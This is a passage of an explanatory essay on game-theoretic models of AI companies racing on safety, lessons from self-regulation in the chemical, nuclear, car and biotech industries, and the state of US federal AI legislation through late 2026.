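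One of Gan's results is discouraging for safety measures that don't slow companies down. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would shift more computing power from customers to research and race faster. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, but only from 75% to about 54%. For similar reasons, Gan expects that the White House Accord won't slow the race, because it covers controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. The audits could still reduce the risk in other ways.

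### The race to build the first powerful AI

An older, simpler model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, assigned at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect that probability.

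A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, as long as the AI is safe. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much skill matters. If *μ* is large, the most capable team will probably win even if it is careful, but if *μ* is close to 0, the team that takes the most risk wins.

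Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They begin with teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the reduction adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

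With *μ* and enmity (*e*) both equal to 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams still have a 60% chance of disaster. Lower enmity reduces the danger because teams mind losing to a careful rival less.

More surprisingly, the teams are safest if they know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know both. With full information, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes more risk when it knows a rival is close behind. If its lead is only 0.3 and *e* is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

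When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

More teams usually mean more danger, but again not always. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%, but with *μ* = 4 it lowers the chance from 4.7% to 4.0%.

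In most later models, having more competitors increases the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed. In Gan's main model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. But having fewer competitors usually means higher prices and more power for those that remain.

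The results of *Racing to the Precipice* depend heavily on its assumptions. In its model, the first team to finish wins everything, and any extra safety lowers a team's score. Real companies can come second and still make a lot of money, and some safety work makes a product more attractive. The model also has no customers, courts or regulators, and the teams race only once, so they can't punish a rival that cuts corners or reward one that takes care.

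The result about information concerns what teams know about capabilities, so it does not mean that AI companies should keep everything secret. A company may be tempted to hurry if it learns that a rival has nearly caught up, but proof that the rival has finished its safety tests may reassure it. Askell and colleagues mean this second kind of information when they recommend more openness.

### Whether a shared catastrophe deters everyone

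Shah replied to worries about racing by saying that extinction is worse than losing, but teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take risks even though a disaster would ruin everyone. Every team scores 0 if a disaster happens, and no team prefers that to a rival's success. Each team still accepts some extra danger in exchange for a better chance of winning.

The worked example shows why sharing the harm may not help. Suppose an accident at either company costs each of them 20, perhaps because the public turns against both. If both cut corners, each earns 8 but expects to lose 2 from its own possible accident and 2 from its rival's, which leaves 4. If one of them goes back to finishing its tests, it earns 4 and still expects to lose 2 from its rival's accident, which leaves 2, so it is better off cutting corners. Each company has more to lose from the race than before, but it can remove only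 the risk it adds itself, and it would give up 4 in earnings to avoid an expected loss of 2.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) takes this reasoning to an extreme. If a catastrophe would hurt both competitors equally, and would be equally likely whether either one hurried or waited, its size has no effect on their decisions. Tan concludes that the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't discourage the race, and that smaller disasters along the way won't either.

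This depends on Tan's strong assumptions that whoever comes second gets almost nothing and that the rival will go ahead regardless, so waiting protects nobody. If one company could make the catastrophe even slightly less likely by waiting, the size of the catastrophe would again affect its decision. Tan acknowledges a more hopeful 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan says the results differ because their model covers a choice made before the race begins, while the companies in Tan's model are already racing.

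The most useful answer to Shah's argument is probably conditional. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that care only about profit and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research and society's preparations advance at a fixed pace. When the more advanced company gets ahead of them, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

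Of the two patterns mainly studied, racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the risk of a shared catastrophe is low. When the risk is high, only pacing is stable, meaning that the leader stops at some point and waits for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, so the companies may race or hold back depending on what they expect of each other. Pacing is easier to sustain if safety research advances faster or the companies care more about future profits. A large enough risk of a shared catastrophe can therefore deter self-interested companies from racing.

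Companies also have to be able to see what their rivals are doing. In Tan's model, a company that waits lets its rival win, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival may respond to a pause by pausing too. Fudenberg and Koh show that mutual pausing is harder to sustain if companies can hide their best models for a while before releasing them, because a company could then build a large lead before its rival could react.

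In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange. In the paper's model, when the risk is high, a company wants to stop only if its rival also stops.

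If each company learns too slowly that its rival has decided to stop, both may keep going until disaster strikes, even though both would rather stop together. The same can happen if each thinks the other may be reckless enough never to stop. With little trust, the companies always race to disaster. With somewhat more, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and with a lot of trust there is little danger that two sensible companies will race forever. Faster news doesn't always help, because a company that can quickly confirm its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

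These models treat the size of the risk as common knowledge, but AI companies disagree about it. Askell and colleagues point out that such disagreements make cooperation harder. A company that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely sees little reason to slow down, and its more worried rivals must then decide whether to let it get ahead. Shah's argument is strongest if all the leading companies share his view that extinction is a real possibility.

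### When a rival's lead looks more dangerous

Even a company that cares only about the public may decide to race. Suppose it thinks its next model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a rival's has a 10% chance. If it expects the first model released to dominate the market, it may conclude that releasing its own quickly is safer. Askell and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a company believes its own system is worse than no system but releases it because a rival's would be worse still.

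Raising the returned share would not solve this problem. Even a company that bore all the harm from any disaster would want to keep a rival it considered more dangerous from winning. But the rival may think the first company is the more dangerous one. If so, each hurries to protect the world from the other, and both take less care than either would have alone.

*Racing to the Precipice* describes a mild form of this problem. When teams know only their own capability, the less capable teams also choose less safety, so a capable team that became much more careful could lose to one that takes greater risks. For two teams with *μ* = 1, the formula for this case gives a one-in-three chance of disaster even when enmity is zero. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when there are too many companies, the companies race even though they can expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

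The argument for releasing first is convenient for a company that wants to race anyway, since it lets the company describe the profitable choice as the responsible one. It also depends on the company's judgement that it is safer than its rivals, which outsiders may have no way to check. And it works only if releasing first keeps the rival's model out of use. If both companies release their models, the public faces the risks of both and loses whatever safety work the first company skipped. Anthropic now makes its willingness to pause depend partly on how far ahead of its competitors it is.

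Governments can reason in the same way about other countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. National regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom between companies in one country, but stopping one across borders is much harder. Even if a law or agreement made every American company take more care, each could still argue that a Chinese company might get there first.

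## The case that self-regulation works under certain conditions

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies can sometimes avoid a race if each soon sees what the other is doing. People who hold the third view think details like this matter most. They think an industry's safety record depends less on its companies' motives than on its institutions: who inspects the companies, who sees the results, and what happens to a company that breaks its word. These arrangements differ between industries, so the history of other industries can help show which arrangements work.

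In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Wildeford treats voluntary commitments as a normal stage on the way to law. For example, early airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and federal aviation rules later built on them. Companies find out which practices work, the good ones spread, and the government can then require them of the remaining companies. In the meantime, companies have a reason to keep their promises, because breaking them could bring public anger and a stricter law. Wildeford adds that this works only if governments and the public pay attention.

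He also doubts that AI leaves enough time for the usual process, which took decades in aviation. That process also normally relies on learning from disasters. After a dam collapse killed 78 people at Austin, Pennsylvania, in 1911, the state passed its first dam safety law. An AI disaster might be too large for anyone to learn from.

Self-regulation can fail in three familiar ways. Suppose the restaurants in a seaside town create a hygiene badge after a food-poisoning scandal. The restaurant with the dirtiest kitchen is the keenest to join, which is adverse selection. Another restaurant puts up the badge and stops cleaning behind the fridge because nobody checks, which is moral hazard. A café that never joins still gets customers who have heard that the town is safe again, which is free riding. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses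 all three problems and points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

Some scholars think informal pressure can overcome these problems. Restaurant owners who meet every month, for example, might shame an owner whose kitchen has mice, start to take pride in clean kitchens, and teach each other how to keep them clean. The American chemical industry tried something like this on a large scale.

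### Chemical companies without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the failures of careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all.

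The codes covered how a company should organise its safety work, but they did not specify how much pollution was acceptable. One code required companies to keep reducing their waste, and a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled any. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other.

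*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked by comparing members with non-members. This was possible because US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. The study used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were members in 1996. Members were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

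King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally release in each branch of the industry and each year, and measured how far each factory was above or below that amount. This let them compare a big paint factory with a small one without treating the big one as careless just because it released more.

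They found that companies were more likely to be members if they were large, well known or focused on chemicals, which makes sense because such companies have the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than others in the same branch of the industry were also more likely to be members. They may have joined because they had the most to learn from the programme, or because membership could help them hide their poor performance.

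In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but few companies joined or left during those years, so this analysis had little data for estimating the effect of membership. King and Lenox therefore have good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress relative to other companies, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

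Toxicity-weighted releases across the industry did fall by nearly half. Progress sped up after 1990, but almost entirely among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect, though little of that effect came from members carrying it out.

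The study has other limits. It measured only releases of toxic chemicals, and members may have done better on other things, such as worker accidents. The statistical models explained only a small part of the variation in companies' progress. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Still, the result fits *Policing Pollution* (1994), an earlier Australian study that identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care.

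King and Lenox's explanation applies well beyond chemicals. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish they live on, whereas the chemical companies were protecting their reputation, since pollution hurt them mainly by damaging it. A trade association can improve an industry's reputation by reducing pollution or through public relations. Membership may also work as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a company can point out that it followed the industry's accepted practice.

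The industry later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. King has since written, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. The 2000 result therefore applies to a version without penalties or outside checks, and does not show that Responsible Care has failed ever since.

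### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the most serious operating accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. That year the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experts to inspect its members' plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The book, which draws on well over a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and credits INPO with much of the change that followed.

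The book's title refers to the operators' shared position. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so badly run plants put even the best-run ones at risk. But chemical companies were in a similar position after Bhopal, so a shared reputation can't fully explain INPO's success.

King and Lenox, who discuss Rees's work, also note that there were fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies and that government regulation limited competition between the operators. An electricity company with its own territory could shut a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a careless neighbour. In the worked example of two AI companies, this is like reducing the extra profit a company earns by cutting corners when the other does not. Because INPO's members had less to gain by cheating, their experience may not apply to companies in a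 close commercial race.

INPO also had the government behind it. Twice it showed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". Operators had reason to listen to INPO's inspectors, who understood reactors and worked for the industry, but an operator that ignored them risked an inspection by the NRC, which could close the plant.

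This case is persuasive, but it is harder to test than the chemical one. Rees relied on interviews and close observation, and had no group of American operators outside INPO to compare with its members. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes reform coming from both new industry organisations and Washington. Because the government was changing its own rules at the same time, it is difficult to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

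The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of favouring the industry and reported, from the NRC's own data, that some high-priority safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. The Project is a campaigning group, and it was criticising the NRC, not INPO. But if it was right, the NRC was a weaker threat behind INPO than the image of a gorilla suggests. Perhaps an occasional shutdown was enough to frighten operators, or perhaps safety improved less than Rees thought.

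### Cars and genetic engineering

American car makers had no equivalent of INPO before 1966. They decided separately which safety features to offer, and often sold them as extras. In 1956 Ford advertised a safety package that included optional seat belts and a padded dashboard, and Chevrolet outsold Ford that year. Many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell, although Chevrolet may have sold more cars for other reasons. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other makers use the design. American manufacturers made front lap belts standard only in 1964, after several states had begun to require them. In 1966 Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for all new cars.

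This order of events suggests that law, and the prospect of more law, made belts standard when customer demand had not. But belts were becoming more familiar over the same years, and the dates alone can't show which cause mattered more. The case does show that even a visible feature that protects the buyers themselves may take a long time to become standard.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them worried that an experiment might create a dangerous microbe. With the help of scientific journals, they proposed a moratorium on some of the work. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on recommendations for doing the research safely. Loke reports in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* that a large part of their motive was to avoid outside regulation. Well-known scientists such as Paul Berg and David Baltimore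 supported the recommendations, while others, including James Watson, voted against them.

The purely voluntary period was short, because the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's biomedical research, made the recommendations a condition of its grants. Biologists who ignored them risked losing their laboratory's funding. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that experts can write sensible rules quickly than that they will follow them for years without a penalty. It also concerned a small academic field. Loke quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought a voluntary agreement would be far harder to reach now that there are more researchers and commercial pressure has made them more competitive.

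Loke looked for other cases in which scientists or companies had governed a risky technology themselves, and from 20 leads chose six that seemed similar enough to AI to study. Self-regulation was more likely when the danger was obvious, the government seemed ready to step in, and the field was small. Support from well-known scientists, or from powerful customers or journals, also helped. For example, four companies made 80% of the world's synthetic DNA, and large drug companies that bought from them pressed them to check orders and customers.

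Two of Loke's cases suggest that self-regulation doesn't always need a government threat to succeed. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to keep nuclear research from Germany, and no threat of regulation seems to have influenced them. The makers of synthetic DNA agreed on standards before the US health department published its own, weaker ones. However, Loke spent only an hour or two on each of the 20 leads, calls the work unpolished, and mainly asks what makes people attempt self-governance rather than what makes it succeed.

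### Acting before the government does

Companies often adopt rules in the hope of avoiding stricter ones, as six Wall Street firms did in 1995 when they tightened controls on how they sold derivatives. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this for pollution. In their model, companies first decide how far to cut pollution voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to campaign for a law. If consumers campaign, both sides lobby, and the result depends on how much each spends.

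In a simplified example with invented figures, a law would be worth $10 million to the people who live near some factories, but campaigning for it would cost them $4 million, leaving them a net gain of $6 million. If the companies voluntarily make pollution cuts worth slightly more than $6 million to the residents, the residents are better off not campaigning, and the companies avoid both the law and the cost of fighting it.

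If campaigning costs only $1 million, the companies have to offer cuts worth more than $9 million. If it costs more than $10 million, nobody will campaign and the companies don't have to offer anything. A stronger threat therefore usually produces more voluntary action. But Maxwell and colleagues note that if campaigning becomes too cheap, the cuts needed to prevent it may cost the companies so much that they prefer to make no voluntary cuts and fight the law instead.

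The companies also have a collective-action problem, because each would like the others to make the cuts. Maxwell and colleagues find that companies can prevent regulation in more situations if they act together, and they think antitrust law should allow industries to coordinate voluntary cuts.

To test the theory, the researchers examined releases of 17 toxic chemicals in US states from 1987 to 1992. These chemicals were largely unregulated, yet total releases fell by 40%. They used membership per head in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a measure of the threat of regulation in each state. A state with many members presumably has more people who care about pollution and are already organised.

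The causation might also run the other way, if environmentalists prefer to live in clean states. So the researchers predicted each state's membership from other factors, such as its residents' education and voting, and compared releases with the predicted figure. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of goods that their main polluting industries shipped. The published version, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), also concludes that a greater threat of regulation led companies to cut their releases.

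This is better evidence than a story about one industry, but states with many graduates and few Republican voters differ from other states in more than their conservation groups. Their companies may have newer factories, for instance. Companies also have other reasons to pollute less, such as avoiding future lawsuits, preventing boycotts and attracting fewer inspections (Innes and Sam, 2008). Some of these reasons would be stronger in states with many environmentalists, even if no new law were likely.

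Publicity probably mattered too. The EPA first released its data on individual factories in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues cite research by Konar and Cohen showing that the companies whose share prices fell most on that news later cut their releases more than others in their industries. The publicity may have prompted these cuts by making a law more likely, as the theory suggests, or by embarrassing managers and worrying investors.

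Maxwell and colleagues give conditions under which voluntary cuts leave both companies and consumers better off than a political fight would, mainly because nobody has to pay for the fight. But in the example, the residents get cuts worth $6 million, while the law would have given them $10 million. A company that makes cuts to prevent a law has a reason to make only as many as that takes.

### Whether companies follow through

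A company may make a promise under threat and then not keep it. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police their own compliance with the law, and Short and Toffel examined which of these then improved.

Sites were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor record were also less likely to follow through, so self-regulation worked worst for the companies that most needed to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement. Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, summarises the lesson as regulators' "watchful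 eyes more than their shaking fists", and reports Short's suggestion that activists can help with the monitoring.

This can be reconciled with Maxwell and colleagues' finding that threats work, because the studies involved different threats and outcomes. Maxwell and colleagues studied the threat of a new law that might affect a whole industry, while Short and Toffel studied threats of punishment under an existing law. A general fear of regulation may get companies to act, but a manager who signs a commitment to escape a penalty may lose interest once that risk has passed. Companies that volunteer without a specific threat may also be the ones that already meant to improve.

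The Clean Air Act applied to every site in this study, whether or not the site had made a voluntary commitment. Close inspection made voluntary commitments work better in an industry that already had a law, inspectors and fines, so the study can't show how well companies keep their commitments when no law applies.

### A model of voluntary commitments in AI

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises and punishment to a model of a race between AI developers. Under its proposal, developers can refuse a safety commitment but face a penalty if they make one and break it.

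Two developers race over about 100 rounds for a large prize, earning small amounts along the way. In the main example, a careless developer moves 1.5 steps for every step a careful one takes, as in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Precautions also cost a little each round. If both developers finish together, they share the prize. A developer that has skipped precautions may have a disaster and lose everything.

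When the chance of disaster is low, both developers do better by skipping precautions, because they finish in two-thirds of the time. Ignoring the small earnings along the way, this holds below 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is a careless developer's speed relative to a careful one. With *s* = 1.5, the threshold is about 33%. Above it, they would do better if both took care, but each can still gain by skipping precautions and beating the other to the whole prize. Once the chance of disaster reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%, self-interest is enough to make them careful. The developers therefore need another reason to take precautions only when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%.

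Han and colleagues then let the two developers make a commitment before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both make it. Each developer can follow one of five strategies.

| Strategy | Makes the commitment? | What it does in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Takes care if the other developer also committed, skips precautions if not, and punishes a partner that cheats |
| Quiet partner | Yes | Does the same as the enforcer but leaves the punishing to others |
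| Cheat | Yes | Always skips precautions |
| Careful outsider | No | Always takes care |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always skips precautions |

Punishment slows both the cheat and the enforcer. In one version, the cheat loses a full step per round and the enforcer loses 0.3 of a step. In another, both lose a full step. The researchers simulate 100 developers that usually copy more successful strategies and occasionally try a new one at random. They then calculate which strategies become common.

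When the chance of disaster is low, most developers become open risk-takers. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, enforcers dominate. At higher levels of risk, careful outsiders are the most common. If punishing a cheat hurts the enforcer as much as the cheat, some cheats survive, so enforcers need a way to punish that does little harm to themselves. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation. They get similar results if an outside institution, such as the European Union, does the punishing, although smaller penalties work less well in the middle range.

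Enforcers succeed partly because they also skip precautions when they meet a developer that has not committed, so that developer gains no lead by refusing. This protects the enforcers, but one refusal can make both developers careless. Such a commitment therefore makes the public safer only if almost everyone joins.

The researchers compare this system with blanket regulation, which punishes every developer that skips precautions, whether or not it promised to take them. When the risk is low, blanket punishment can stop developers from taking risks that are worthwhile in the model. When the risk is moderate and punishment is costly to carry out, more developers skip precautions under blanket punishment than under voluntary commitments. A regulator that knew the exact risk could avoid blocking worthwhile risks by punishing only when the risk was high enough, but Han and colleagues doubt that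 a regulator could know the risk early in a technology's development.

The case against blanket regulation depends heavily on who bears the losses from a disaster. In this model, a disaster wipes out the careless developer's winnings and hurts nobody else, so the developer bears effectively all of the loss. This is why a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable in the model. If outsiders also lost ten times the value of the prize, the same arithmetic would put the limit at about 3%, and blanket regulation would be too strict in far fewer cases. The model also assumes that developers know when a partner has cheated.

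Han and colleagues distinguish their proposal from ordinary pledges and guidelines, which nobody can enforce. They find that commitments succeed only when breaking them carries a penalty, so their results do not support relying on a company's unenforced promise to be careful.

### Five conditions, and how strong the evidence is

Famous cases are a biased sample. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations adopt environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusts. Loke's two most successful cases, Szilard's campaign and Asilomar, were already well known, whereas few people remember the unsuccessful attempts at self-governance in nanotechnology. An industry may also avoid disaster partly by luck, because its technology was less dangerous than people feared. The chemical and nuclear power industries each organised themselves after a terrible accident, so neither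 case shows that companies will do the same in time to prevent the first one.

With those limits in mind, the evidence suggests that self-regulation is more likely to work under five conditions.

1. **The industry has few members.** Nuclear operators, makers of synthetic DNA and the biologists at Asilomar all belonged to small groups, as do frontier AI companies. But these groups differed from larger ones in other ways too. Maxwell and colleagues also cite research by Arora and Cason that found more voluntary pollution cuts in industries where a few companies did not dominate. The support for this condition is therefore suggestive at best.

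2. **The members share a reputation.** There is good evidence that a shared reputation gives companies a reason to organise, since it did so in both chemicals and nuclear power, and the chemical companies with the most to lose were the likeliest to join. It does not ensure that they do the work. Responsible Care's members had a shared reputation, and they still improved no faster than other companies.

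3. **Others can observe what members do.** This is one of the better-supported conditions. Short and Toffel found that closely watched sites kept their commitments more often, and the companies that investors punished most when the EPA published its data later made larger cuts. King's article for the Tuck School also lists clear and impartial evaluation among the features of effective programmes. Most of this evidence comes from pollution, which is easier to measure than the care a company takes to prevent a rare disaster.

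4. **Members that break the rules face a penalty.** Responsible Care had no real penalties and disappointing results, while INPO could turn to a regulator that could close a plant. The contrast is striking, but the claim that penalties made the difference rests largely on the nuclear case, in which there were also fewer companies and less competition. Han and colleagues' model supports the same conclusion in theory. King and Lenox suspect that the penalties have to come from well-informed outsiders, because a trade association has neither the legal freedom nor much desire to punish its own members.

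5. **The government might plausibly regulate if the industry fails.** The data on toxic releases support this condition, as do the histories of INPO and Asilomar, although Szilard's physicists managed without it. The evidence is stronger that a threat gets companies to start than that it gets them to do enough. If the threat fades, companies that acted only to avoid a law lose their reason to continue.

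## Whether US federal regulation will stall

Companies seem more likely to regulate themselves when they believe the government might otherwise regulate them. Many people doubt that the US government will. Some expect Congress to pass no binding safety law for frontier AI before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Others expect it never to pass one, and a few talk as if no government anywhere will impose binding rules on the companies.

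AI companies already face binding rules in California and the European Union. US federal regulation still looks more likely than not to stall until 2029, though less likely than it did in the summer of 2026. A permanent stall is much less plausible, because one disaster or election can change what Congress is willing to do.

### What the Trump administration has done

In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. Trump rescinded it soon after he returned to office in January 2025, and Congress did not replace it with rules of its own, according to Boston 25 News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. The new administration also turned the government's AI Safety Institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) expected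 the renamed body to focus more on promoting innovation.

An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, so the next president can cancel Trump's orders as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's. But Trump's orders show what he wants, and he has spent more effort on limiting state AI laws than on writing federal ones.

Many technology companies would rather follow one federal rule than fifty state rules. They can get that through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. In 2025 a budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote is strong evidence that senators did not want to block state laws without a federal replacement, but much weaker evidence of whether they would vote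 for a federal safety law.

Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, pointed out within days that a president can't repeal a state law by order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission had no such authority either.

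But pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it before any judge had decided the case. Butler's group complained that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado might have rewritten the law anyway, so the lawsuits may be only part of the reason it did.

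In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The summary of the proposal in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, but not catastrophic accidents with frontier models. Republicans still could not agree on the proposal. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported divisions over whether platforms should be liable for harm to children, how to protect creators whose work AI companies train on, and what to do about data centres.

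The administration has paid some attention to frontier risks, but only through voluntary measures. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that officials had finished the framework for these reviews but had not revealed its contents or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly seen a draft and sent edits. Five Democratic senators wrote to ask for details.

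### What one senator's objection proves

On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets a bill pass quickly if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected, and the bill went no further that day.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill so new that it had no number. Under the bill, an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department would have set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national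 security.

Cruz said he shared the concern about AI safety, but that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against losing to China.

Two weeks earlier, Rand Paul of Kentucky had blocked a bill from a fellow Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, in the same way. The bill would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. Paul objected that the requirement might reach search engines and medical software, according to *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). He offered a committee to study the subject, but Kennedy declined because he thought another study would cause more delay.

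Neither objection is good evidence that most senators opposed the bill. A single senator can block unanimous consent, and senators sometimes request it to draw attention to a bill that they know won't pass that day. It isn't known how many senators would have voted for either proposal.

The failure of the Senate's bipartisan talks is more informative, because Cruz, a powerful Republican, said he wanted a law and had a willing Democratic partner, yet they couldn't agree on a text. He had been negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. In mid-September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described their bill as the most likely route to action that year. By the end of the month the talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett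 and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

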